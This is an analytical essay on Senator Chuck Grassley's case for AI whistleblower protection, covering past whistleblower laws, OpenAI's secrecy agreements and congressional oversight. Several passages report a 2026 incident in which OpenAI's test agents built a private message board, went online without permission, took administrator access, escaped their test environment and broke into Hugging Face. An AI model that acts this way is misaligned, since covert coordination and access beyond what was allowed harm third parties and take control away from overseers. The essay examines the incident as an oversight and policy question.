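# Chuck Grassley's case for whistleblower protection at AI companies

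## Grassley's record on whistleblowers and the gap in existing law

Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has represented Iowa in the US Senate since 1981, argues that people who work at artificial intelligence (AI) companies need legal protection when they report dangers or wrongdoing. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would forbid their employers to punish them for such reports. By then he had spent some forty years working on laws for people who expose fraud and misconduct, mostly in government agencies and their contractors, and he makes much the same argument about AI companies.

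Suppose an engineer at a private AI company tests a new model and finds that it can break into hospital computer networks. Her managers plan to release it anyway, so she takes her test results to the staff of a Senate committee. She is a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation. If a law forbids her employer to punish her for the report, the report is a protected disclosure. If the company fires, demotes or threatens her because of a protected disclosure, that is retaliation. When she joined, she probably signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids her to share specified information. When she leaves, the company may ask her to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would forbid her to criticise it. If her colleagues see all this and keep their own worries to themselves because they fear punishment, lawful or not, that is a chilling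 effect.

Grassley's own definition is looser. In a June 2025 interview, which his office excerpted in *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview* (2025), he said that a whistleblower "can be anybody" who knows that something isn't right, including people who would never call themselves whistleblowers. His examples were a broken law, stolen public money and unpaid taxes. The engineer's problem is none of these, since nobody has stolen anything and releasing the model may be legal.

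### Paying people to expose fraud

Grassley's best-known law concerns fraud against the government. In his first Senate term he worked with Ernie Fitzgerald, a Pentagon analyst who helped him show that defence contractors were charging taxpayers $640 for a toilet seat and $435 for a hammer. Grassley recounts this in *The False Claims Act Works* (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 2026). The False Claims Act dates from the Civil War, when suppliers sold the Union Army blind and diseased mules. Congress weakened it badly during the Second World War. By 1981, according to a report that Grassley cites, the Justice Department had taken civil action in only 28 of the 393 civil fraud cases that other agencies had sent it, or about 7%.

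His amendments, which President Reagan signed on 27 October 1986, revived *qui tam* lawsuits, named from a Latin phrase about someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. For example, an employee who knows that a contractor billed the army for safety tests it never ran can sue on the government's behalf, at first in secret, and give her evidence to the Justice Department. The department investigates and then either takes over the case or leaves her to pursue it. If the case succeeds, the contractor owes up to three times what the government lost, plus penalties. The employee receives between 15% and 30% of the recovery, with the higher shares going to people who pursued the case without the department's help. The amendments also let her sue her employer if it retaliates.

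Grassley puts the total recovered since 1986 at more than $85 billion, with a record of over $6.8 billion in the last fiscal year. Not all of that came from whistleblowers, since the government also opens its own cases. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers' tips accounted for about 70% of the civil recoveries between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. Grassley also credits the law with deterring "untold billions" more in fraud, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

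Even using the smaller number, the law is good evidence that insiders find things the government misses. Its relevance to AI is less clear. A successful fraud case recovers money, which the government can use to pay the whistleblower and anyone can use to judge the results. A warning about a model that has not yet hurt anybody recovers no money, and Luskin notes that Grassley's AI bill offers no awards. Grassley's argument for the bill therefore has to rest on protection alone, and his work on behalf of federal employees is a closer precedent for that.

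### Federal employees and the anti-gag rule

*Report Highlights Failures FBI Whistleblower Protection Rules*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, says that Grassley co-wrote both the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which shields federal employees from retaliation, and the 2012 law that updated it. In *Whistleblower Protections*, a Senate floor speech on the Act's 25th anniversary, Grassley (2014) said that Congress had made an earlier attempt in 1978 and that much remained to do. He announced a Senate whistleblower protection caucus the same day, as Wilmoth (2014) reported in *Senator Grassley Announces Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus*. The caucus started work early the next year with members from both parties, and several well-known whistleblowers attended the launch, according to his office's *Grassley Leads Bipartisan Group of Senators in Launching Whistleblower Protection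 Caucus* (2015). The caucus is an informal group that can help find co-sponsors for bills but cannot pass them. Grassley still co-chairs it and has usually worked with Democrats on whistleblower bills.

Grassley's objections to secrecy agreements also began with the government's own. Since 1988 almost every federal spending law has carried an "anti-gag" provision, which he championed and which the 2012 update made permanent. When an agency has its staff sign a nondisclosure agreement, the agreement must state that it does not override their right to report misconduct to Congress or to an inspector general, a large agency's internal watchdog. Agencies left this statement out anyway. In May 2013 Grassley asked the attorney general what the Justice Department had done to comply and got no reply. He wrote again that November, when he also had reason to think that the FBI was breaking the rule.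 In February 2014 his office published the unanswered letters in *Grassley Presses Answers Possible Whistleblower Violations Justice Department*, and in April he widened the complaint to federal agencies in general.

Ten years later, Grassley wrote to the watchdog at AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteer service. In the letter, dated 11 March 2024, he complained that agencies were still issuing agreements without the required statement and that the omission "has a chilling effect". He repeated the point in a floor speech on 30 July 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024). Two days later he sent his letter about NDAs to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

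Grassley had raised concerns about NDAs at federal agencies for a decade before he turned to AI companies, so it would be hard to attribute his worry to hostility toward technology companies. The episode also shows that a right may do little for an employee whose contract leaves it out. However, Grassley documented only that paragraphs were missing from the agreements, and he inferred that their absence kept employees silent. The anti-gag provision governs the agreements that federal agencies write for their own staff, not AI companies' contracts.

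### Who has protection now

The United States has no single whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Legal protection for the engineer who found the hospital problem therefore depends on where she works and exactly what she reports.

The Whistleblower Protection Act gives federal employees fairly strong protection. It protects them when they disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if they can't show that anyone broke a law. But it does not cover employees of private companies.

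Congress has protected whistleblowers at private companies one industry at a time. Luskin's list includes nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. In finance, at least, Congress acted after the damage was done. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to one law and the crash of 2008 led to another. An engineer who reported a cracked pipe at a reactor could invoke a statute. Whistleblower Network News made the same comparison in *Congress Introduces "Urgently Needed" AI Whistleblower Bill* when Grassley introduced his bill, writing that people who raise safety concerns about AI have no equivalent of the nuclear and airline laws.

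Other protections depend on the kind of wrongdoing. If the engineer's company had sold its model to the Pentagon with faked test results, she could sue under the False Claims Act. If it had lied to investors about the model, she could go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and runs a whistleblower programme that Grassley helped to create in 2010. Most conscientious employees tell their boss first, but the programme protects only people who report to the SEC itself or to certain officials. Someone who tells only her direct superior is not protected, as the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) explained when he and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren reintroduced a bill to close the gap.

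None of this helps much when conduct is dangerous but legal. Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and warned a government body.

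State law fills little of the gap. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though Sayidali and colleagues name one exception, New York. California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers warnings about danger only if the risk is "catastrophic," meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The engineer might well believe that her company's model could shut down a hospital but not know whether the harm would meet that threshold.

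These writers are not neutral. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports employees at the leading AI companies, and all three want Congress to pass a stronger version of Grassley's bill. Luskin, who began her career in whistleblower law, also favours the bill. Still, their account of existing coverage can be checked against the statutes, and it is accurate with one exception that gets too little attention. Federal law already protects employees of defence contractors who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that in May 2026 the Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, which would extend protection to cases in which a federal official orders the reprisal. Several leading AI companies have held Pentagon contracts, so some of their employees may have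 more protection than the usual account suggests. It is uncertain how far that protection would extend to a danger in a product the Pentagon never bought.

Existing law therefore gives AI workers some protection. Those who report fraud on the government have had strong rights since 1986. The gap affects workers who report a serious danger that breaks no law, at a company or on a product with no government contract. Few laws yet regulate the newest AI systems, so a good share of the important warnings about them could fall into this gap.

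### Grassley's moves on AI, and how to read them

Grassley took up AI in the summer of 2024 as ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, that is, its most senior member from the minority party. A ranking member can write to a company but cannot normally force it to answer. Republicans won the Senate that November, and since January 2025 he has chaired the Judiciary Committee, a post he had also held in the late 2010s. His main steps on AI are these:

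- July 2024, as ranking member of the Budget Committee: he issued a statement criticising OpenAI's agreements with its staff, after whistleblowers had complained about them to the SEC. His aides spoke with the company on 19 and 29 July and asked for records.
- 1 August 2024, in the same post: he put his questions about the agreements in writing to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in Grassley's letter of that date (2024), and asked for answers by 15 August.
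- 15 May 2025, as chairman of the Judiciary Committee: he introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats.
- June 2025, as chairman: he defended the bill in an interview with A Starting Point, a website on which politicians explain their positions.
- June 2026, as chairman: he and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it has to pass.

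Grassley's chairmanship gives him limited control over the bill because the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which Bill Cassidy of Louisiana chairs. Sayidali and colleagues think the defence amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

The sources for Grassley's views on whistleblower protection carry different weight. He signed the letters and gave the floor speeches, so he is responsible for every word of them. The bill is a legal text and defines what he proposes, however anyone describes it. The interview comes closest to Grassley thinking aloud, though his office published it as excerpts, with cuts and bracketed additions. Text under his own name can still contain errors. His article on the False Claims Act dates the first American whistleblower law to 1787, while his staff correctly counted back 248 years to 1778 in the Office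 of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026).

Press releases need the most care because they mix the words of Grassley, his staff and outside groups. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from 2025, quotes the senator in one paragraph. Several others quote a letter from 22 advocacy groups, which makes broader claims than he does about what AI insiders have exposed. His staff wrote the rest, and across three releases their own wording, which does not quote Grassley, has become more cautious on an important point. In the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they stated flatly that AI companies' restrictive agreements create a chilling effect. In the release about the interview they wrote "some AI companies", and in the one about the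 22 groups they referred to the companies' "alleged use" of such agreements.

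## Why Congress needs insiders: Grassley's public statements

Grassley's main argument for the bill takes up one short paragraph, which the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley published when he introduced it in May 2025. He said that whistleblowers are "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace" with a rapidly developing AI industry. His office reused the paragraph in June with a new ending. Like most statements written for a press release, it skips some steps. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

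1. The AI industry is developing rapidly, and Congress has to keep pace with it. (Grassley says this.)
2. People inside AI companies see problems that Congress cannot see from outside. (He does not say this in the paragraph, but the argument fails without it.)
3. Too many of those people feel unable to speak up. (He says this.)
4. If the law clearly protected them, more of them would speak. (He implies this by asking for "crystal clear" protections.)
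5. Congress would then learn of problems in time to do something about them. (He says only that "transparency brings accountability".)

Senator Chris Coons, a co-sponsor, states outright a premise missing from Grassley's statements, and it would be easy to mistakenly attribute it to Grassley. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons's office, Coons says he has long worried about how much more technology companies know about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do.

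### The interview with A Starting Point

Grassley said in an interview with A Starting Point that AI whistleblowers had come to him to say "that things aren't right" and that they wanted to expose it, according to his office. *Senator* (Schweller, 2025) dates the interview to 3 June 2025. He did not say who the whistleblowers were, where they worked or what they had told him. His office cut the transcript at that point, so he may have said more, and he would have good reason to protect his sources. Without those details, nobody outside his office can judge how serious their concerns were.

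In July 2024, Grassley's office gave reporters the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter to the SEC about the company's secrecy agreements, according to AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's NDAs*. The letter is good evidence that AI insiders' complaints were reaching him, but it was about obstacles to speaking out, not a particular dangerous model.

He also called whistleblowers "just patriotic Americans" who want the government to obey the law and spend money as Congress intended. That description fits a Pentagon analyst better than a safety researcher at OpenAI. He then extended the point to AI workers, saying that the law should protect them as it would people "any place in government or in the private sector". This argument is about fairness and doesn't depend on whether Congress learns anything useful. Taken literally, it overstates the legal protection other private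 employees have. It works better as a claim that AI workers should be treated like nuclear and airline workers.

Grassley said that his bill would bring transparency and accountability to the AI sector "before it's too late", but he did not say what it would be too late for. Later in the interview he spoke of letting people report wrongdoing "before more harm is done to the public", which suggests that he had ordinary harms in mind and thought some had already happened. Some people who work on AI safety would take "too late" to mean human extinction, but nothing else in the interview supports that reading.

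Grassley has added little since. His last known public remark on AI insiders came on 30 July 2026, in his remarks for National Whistleblower Appreciation Day, when he listed a bill "to protect AI-related whistleblowers" among several he had introduced, without elaborating. The transcript his office published does not mention OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, although the company had disclosed the break-in that month.

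### The referee and the market

In the same interview, Grassley addressed the possible criticism that the bill is unfriendly to business. He said he believes in free enterprise and supports "pro-business, pro-growth policies", and that the bill is consistent with both because government is "legitimately a referee within the free enterprise system". He added that the bill would not end companies' rights to confidentiality and "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements".

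The comparison with a referee works well for fraud. A company that cheats its customers gains an advantage over honest competitors, and an employee who reports it helps the government enforce a rule that everybody knew. The comparison works less well for the engineer with the hospital problem, whose company may have broken no rule. Grassley could reply that referees also stop play when the field is unsafe. But then the government would be deciding for itself what is too dangerous, which is what many pro-business critics fear.

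He could have given a better answer. The bill would only stop the engineer's company from punishing her for telling someone about the model, and would not let the government block its release. That is a small intrusion into how a company runs its business compared with licensing or compulsory audits.

His promise about confidentiality is harder to accept in full. As he describes the bill, it covers reports to Congress, a federal agency or a supervisor, so it would not protect an employee who gave trade secrets to a competitor. But it would override a clause that forbids employees to talk to Congress, so "any" goes too far. Congress can also publish the documents it receives. When Meta employees gave evidence about child safety to Grassley's committee, the committee made their declarations public, according to a letter from their lawyers that Grassley (2026) attached to his own letter to the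 company.

Grassley also takes the theft of AI secrets seriously. In spring 2026, he and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked nine AI companies how they protect their technology from Chinese espionage, including "corporate infiltration", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. A company that tightened its internal security in response might make whistleblowing harder. Protecting secrets and protecting whistleblowers are compatible only if the law clearly distinguishes a report to Congress from a leak.

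### Do insiders know first?

In excerpts that Senator Chuck Grassley's office published from their June 2025 letter backing the bill, the 22 advocacy groups say that employees "rather than regulators" have "consistently been among the first to warn" about risky technologies. Grassley had not stated this claim himself. The groups mention engineers who exposed powerful AI models released without proper safeguards, former staff who revealed data on harm to young people online, and researchers who came forward when serious risks were ignored. They add that much of the conduct these insiders reported was dangerous but not yet illegal.

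These passages include no company names or dates, and the example about young people seems to concern social media more than AI. Several of the signers, such as the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, exist largely to help whistleblowers, so they are much more likely to hear of cases in which an insider spoke up than of cases in which insiders noticed nothing.

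The Hugging Face incident is a better test, because OpenAI published a timeline of what its staff saw. The test is not Grassley's own argument, since he gave his interview a year before the incident. The agents were the AI systems that escaped from OpenAI's hacking test. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* sets out the dates:

- 12 May 2026: the first entry appeared on a message board that the agents had improvised to communicate with each other.
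- Late May: the agents found a way onto the internet. An internal team saw one of them using the board and going online without permission, but did not understand the implications.
- 26 June: the agents gained administrator access to part of the system.
- 8 July: OpenAI restarted the tests after rebuilding the affected service, and the agents soon had their message board back.
- 10 to 12 July: the agents found and used credentials for Hugging Face.
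- 19 and 20 July: OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity and connected it to the break-in.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI received another warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who co-sponsors Grassley's bill, opened an investigation in September. In a letter to Sam Altman, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI knew "by May 2026" that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards, and he called its later decisions reckless. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach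 of AI startup* (2026).

Hawley's date is right, but "knew" is imprecise. One team had seen the behaviour, and it is unclear whether that team told anyone senior. Insiders therefore had the important facts about six weeks before the break-in, while Congress had none of them. But the team that saw the message board in May did not realise what it was looking at, and a right to report danger is of little use to people who don't recognise the danger.

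The decision on 27 June is more favourable to Grassley's case. Staff saw an alarm and chose to continue. A staff member who disagreed would have had something specific to tell a Senate committee while there was still time to prevent the break-in. It is not clear whether anyone did. Information also came from outside the company. After OpenAI published its account, outside researchers said that the agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

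### What Congress does with a warning

Without an insider, Congress usually has to send a company written questions, which the company can answer badly. In April 2025 Grassley asked Meta about its treatment of a whistleblower. Fifteen months later, he complained that Meta still had not fully answered. Similarly, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, asked OpenAI for the logs of its agents' activity in August 2026 and did not get them. A letter from Representative Greg Casar's office (2026) calls the company's response "insufficient".

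In May 2025, six current and former Meta employees gave Congress declarations and what their lawyers called "troves of documents" about the company's handling of child safety, especially in virtual reality. Two of them testified at a Senate hearing that September. Two others kept supplying information anonymously to congressional staff, including Grassley's, until Meta dismissed them, which their lawyers called retaliation. The case does not concern the most advanced AI models, and the insiders addressed different questions from those Grassley had asked Meta. Still, it shows that employees can give a committee information their employer may never provide.

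A sceptic could argue, with good reason, that Congress already has enough information about AI and lacks the will to regulate it. ABC News reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended safeguards and at least $32 billion in spending in 2024, and that Congress did little to follow up. A bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly, even though many whistleblowers have spoken out on the subject. More disclosures alone would not give Congress the will to act.

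But insiders can also change what Congress wants to do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Other Anthropic researchers issued warnings the same week. Hawley cited the warnings in his letter to Altman (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill motivated largely by Coxon's resignation.

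This is strong evidence that legislators listen to AI insiders, but weaker evidence for Grassley's bill. Coxon spoke without the bill's protection and on social media, which is not among the channels Grassley lists. He also offered a judgement about the companies' priorities, which can make senators pay attention but gives them little to investigate. The bill would matter more to someone who wants to keep her job and has test results to hand over.

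### Reports, audits and government evaluators

Someone who agrees that Congress needs inside information might still prefer to get it from sources other than whistleblowers. The day before Hawley's investigation became public, OpenAI asked Congress to require incident reports, independent assessments and testing before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also endorsed a bill that would require outside reviews of AI models, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models themselves.

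These methods have real advantages over waiting for a whistleblower. They can cover every large company on a regular schedule, and nobody has to risk a career. A whistleblower may see only one team's work, misread it or have a grudge. But each method also has a weakness that an insider can help with:

| Method | What Congress would get | Main weakness | What an insider adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Prompt accounts from every company | The company decides what to report | News of incidents it left out or played down |
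| Independent audits | A check by outside experts | Auditors depend on the access they receive | Advice on where to look and what is missing |
| Government evaluators | Test results that do not come from the company | Testing a model reveals little about managers' decisions | Evidence of who knew about a danger and what they did |

For the Hugging Face incident, a reporting rule might have worked better than a whistleblower law. OpenAI's proposal would require written notice when a model gets around security controls. Under such a rule, the company would have had to notify the government by late June, or arguably in May, whether or not any employee objected. This assumes staff would have recognised the behaviour as something to report, and they might not have in May.

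Outside review was useful but brief. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact their report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts marked in the text. The reviewers also arrived after the break-in, whereas an employee could have spoken up before it.

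Nolan (October 2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. "Alone" is slightly too strong given the outside researchers' findings about further sites, but companies clearly control most of the evidence. Mandatory reporting would loosen that control and make a whistleblower law more useful. If a company were legally required to report that its agents had escaped a test, hiding the escape would be a violation, and an employee who revealed it would no longer have to persuade anyone that the danger was serious enough to count.

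## Secrecy agreements and retaliation: the documents and cases

Grassley argues that AI companies' contracts keep employees from reporting dangers to the government. Most of the public evidence comes from one company, OpenAI, in the spring and summer of 2024.

### What OpenAI's contracts allegedly required

On 1 July 2024 the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, on behalf of anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, asking the SEC to investigate the company. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's contracts with its staff. The firm's press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), sets out the alleged violations.

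Suppose the engineer with the hospital problem had signed such contracts and wanted to tell the SEC that her company had misled investors about the model's safety. If the lawyers are right about the contracts, this is what she would face:

- She would need the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. To get it, she would have to warn the people she wanted to report.
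- She would have promised not to disparage the company, with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- She would have given up any award that the SEC might pay her for useful information.
- She would have to keep the agreement itself confidential, so regulators might never see its terms.

Only the consent requirement comes close to forbidding a report outright, but an employee who read the whole contract without a lawyer could easily conclude that it barred them from going to the SEC.

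The allegations are specific, but outsiders cannot fully check them because the firm kept the complaint confidential to protect its clients. The firm wrote its letter on behalf of "one or more" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, so there may have been only one. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint. The firm also earns its money by representing whistleblowers. One of its press contacts was Sophie Luskin, who is now at Princeton and writes in favour of Grassley's bill, so her support and this complaint are not entirely independent evidence.

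### Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter

The terms for people leaving OpenAI are better documented. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the company's exit agreement after seeing a copy. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a passage from Vox that Futurism quotes. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

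Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. He had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated it at about 85% or more of his family's net worth. Sam Altman responded to the Vox report by saying that OpenAI had never enforced the term and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). OpenAI then dropped the term.

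Altman's assurance came too late to help Kokotajlo decide. A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never intends to carry it out. But the threat didn't work on Kokotajlo, and nobody has counted the employees who signed and then kept a safety concern to themselves. Kokotajlo refused to sign, but he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

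All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and the only current employee who gave his name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. The OpenAI employees' anonymity suggests some fear there, though they may have had other reasons for it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed, said the letter's demands grew out of the NDAs and OpenAI's firing of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024).

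The signers asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Until such a channel existed, they wanted to remain free to raise their concerns publicly, a position that goes further than Grassley's.

### Grassley's questions to OpenAI

In his July 2024 statement, Grassley said that OpenAI's practices "appear to cast a chilling effect" on whistleblowers' right to speak up and to receive compensation. Business Insider reported that he said the company's agreements had to change if the government was to stay ahead of AI, and that he connected the issue to Congress's responsibility for national security. He was right to say "appear", because he had the lawyers' letter but his staff were still trying to get the contracts. Although his statement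 raised compensation, his bill offers no awards.

In his letter to Altman of 1 August, Grassley cited the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, the open letter and two *Washington Post* articles. This evidence is less varied than it looks, because one of the articles, from 13 July, was about the same SEC letter. The other, from 12 July, reported employees' complaints that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. That supports the claim that OpenAI's staff had something worth reporting, but not that their contracts stopped them from reporting it. Grassley himself noted that the episode had led several of them to speak out. He also attributed the open letter to "OpenAI employees", which leaves out the two signers from Google DeepMind.

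He then asked Altman three questions:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests had it received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities? He asked what each request was about and whether OpenAI had allowed the disclosure.
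3. How many SEC investigations had it faced since 2023, on what basis, and with what outcome?

Grassley did not explain why he asked about employees' requests, but the question follows from the alleged consent requirement. If employees had to ask permission, OpenAI should have a record of who asked and what it told them. A single refusal would be much better evidence of obstruction than the wording of a contract. An answer of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that employees had nothing to report or that none dared to ask. Grassley asked Meta much the same question the following April.

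OpenAI responded through the press, where its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, state or local government agency. She added that in May the company had voided its non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, and that it had since updated its documents. The Portland Press Herald, which carried the *Post*'s story, also quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI had voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. Bourgeois had earlier denied that the company cut corners on the GPT-4o tests, though she acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

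This partly answered the first question and did not address the others. A non-disparagement term restricts criticism. It is separate from a term that requires consent before talking to the government or one that waives SEC awards, and Bourgeois mentioned neither of those. A policy that protects reporting may also not reassure an employee whose contract appears to forbid it. Grassley's spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI had not yet provided the agreements his staff had requested. Neither Grassley nor the company appears to have published a full answer since.

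OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement terms several weeks before the whistleblowers' lawyers wrote to the SEC, and the lawyers referred to the company's "prior NDAs". They still wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI and make it tell current and former employees about their rights, according to the press release from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. That was a reasonable request, because someone who had signed the old terms and never heard about the change would still feel bound by them. But Grassley's best evidence describes contracts that OpenAI had already begun to replace. This may be why his staff softened their wording from "restrictive" agreements to the "alleged use" of such agreements, though they gave no reason for the change.

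### Can a private contract violate free speech?

In his June 2025 interview, Senator Chuck Grassley made the stronger claim that agreements stopping people from coming to Congress are "a violation of free speech" and a way of covering up wrongdoing. His office published the remark, which referred to both government and private business.

The constitutional claim could succeed only against the government, because the First Amendment does not restrain private employers. In 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, proposed letting agencies require their staff to sign NDAs covering any non-public information. The National Whistleblower Center (2026) objected that this would violate employees' First Amendment rights. The First Amendment could apply there because the government would be imposing the silence. OpenAI is a private company, and its employees agreed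 to their contracts, even if some felt they had little choice.

Grassley could reply that a judge who enforces a private NDA is using government power to suppress speech, because courts are part of the government. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* in 1991, after newspapers broke a promise to keep a source's name secret. The Court agreed that enforcing the promise would involve government power but held that the First Amendment did not exempt the newspapers from the ordinary law on promises. An AI company could cite that decision against a former employee who broke an NDA.

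Grassley has a better argument in contract law. Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that harms the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, holds that terms which impede its investigations are unenforceable for this reason. A company could then keep its trade secrets from competitors but could not use a contract to stop an employee from talking to investigators. Grassley may have meant only this, or he may have meant that a powerful employer can suppress speech much as a government can. Both would be fair complaints, but they don't make OpenAI's contracts unconstitutional.

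### Why unenforceable agreements still deter people

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, interviewed specialists for *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). Most of them said that broad or unclear NDAs can discourage people from reporting even when a court would probably not enforce the agreements, because employees may not know that. Asking a lawyer costs money, and so does defending against a lawsuit from the company, even if the employee wins. One specialist mentioned a larger fear, that an employee who speaks up will never find another job in her field. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so that fear may be especially strong among their employees.

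Sayidali and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they write that GAO "found" that sweeping NDAs chill reporting. GAO was relaying the views of six organisations, and it used "most" to mean at least four of them. Two of the six were Whistleblower Aid, which represents whistleblowers, and the Government Accountability Project, which signed the advocacy groups' letter for Grassley's bill. GAO did not survey employees or study AI companies.

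FTC officials gave GAO more direct evidence from their own investigations. Some people had refused to cooperate, or had limited what they would say, because of an NDA. Others had agreed to talk only after notifying the company under investigation, as some NDAs require. The officials said this notice gives the company time to prepare its answers. The consent requirement that whistleblowers alleged at OpenAI would create the same problem.

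SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits this kind of interference. According to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, nobody may take "any action to impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication.

The SEC goes further and treats the term itself as a violation, even if the company never invokes it. Legal Dive gives two examples from 2023. The SEC fined D.E. Shaw, an investment firm, $10 million for forbidding employees to share confidential information with outsiders without an exception for SEC whistleblowers. It fined Monolith Resources $225,000 because the company's separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards, which can be 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. Both terms resemble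 those OpenAI's whistleblowers described.

GAO found that by November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 actions against people and companies for impeding reports, including a record 11 in the previous fiscal year. The largest penalty was $18 million, against J.P. Morgan, over agreements with its clients, not its employees.

After the SEC settled seven more cases, Bishop questioned whether the agency had exceeded its authority, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* A company could argue that a contract term it never used does not "impede" anybody, but companies that settle never put that argument to a judge.

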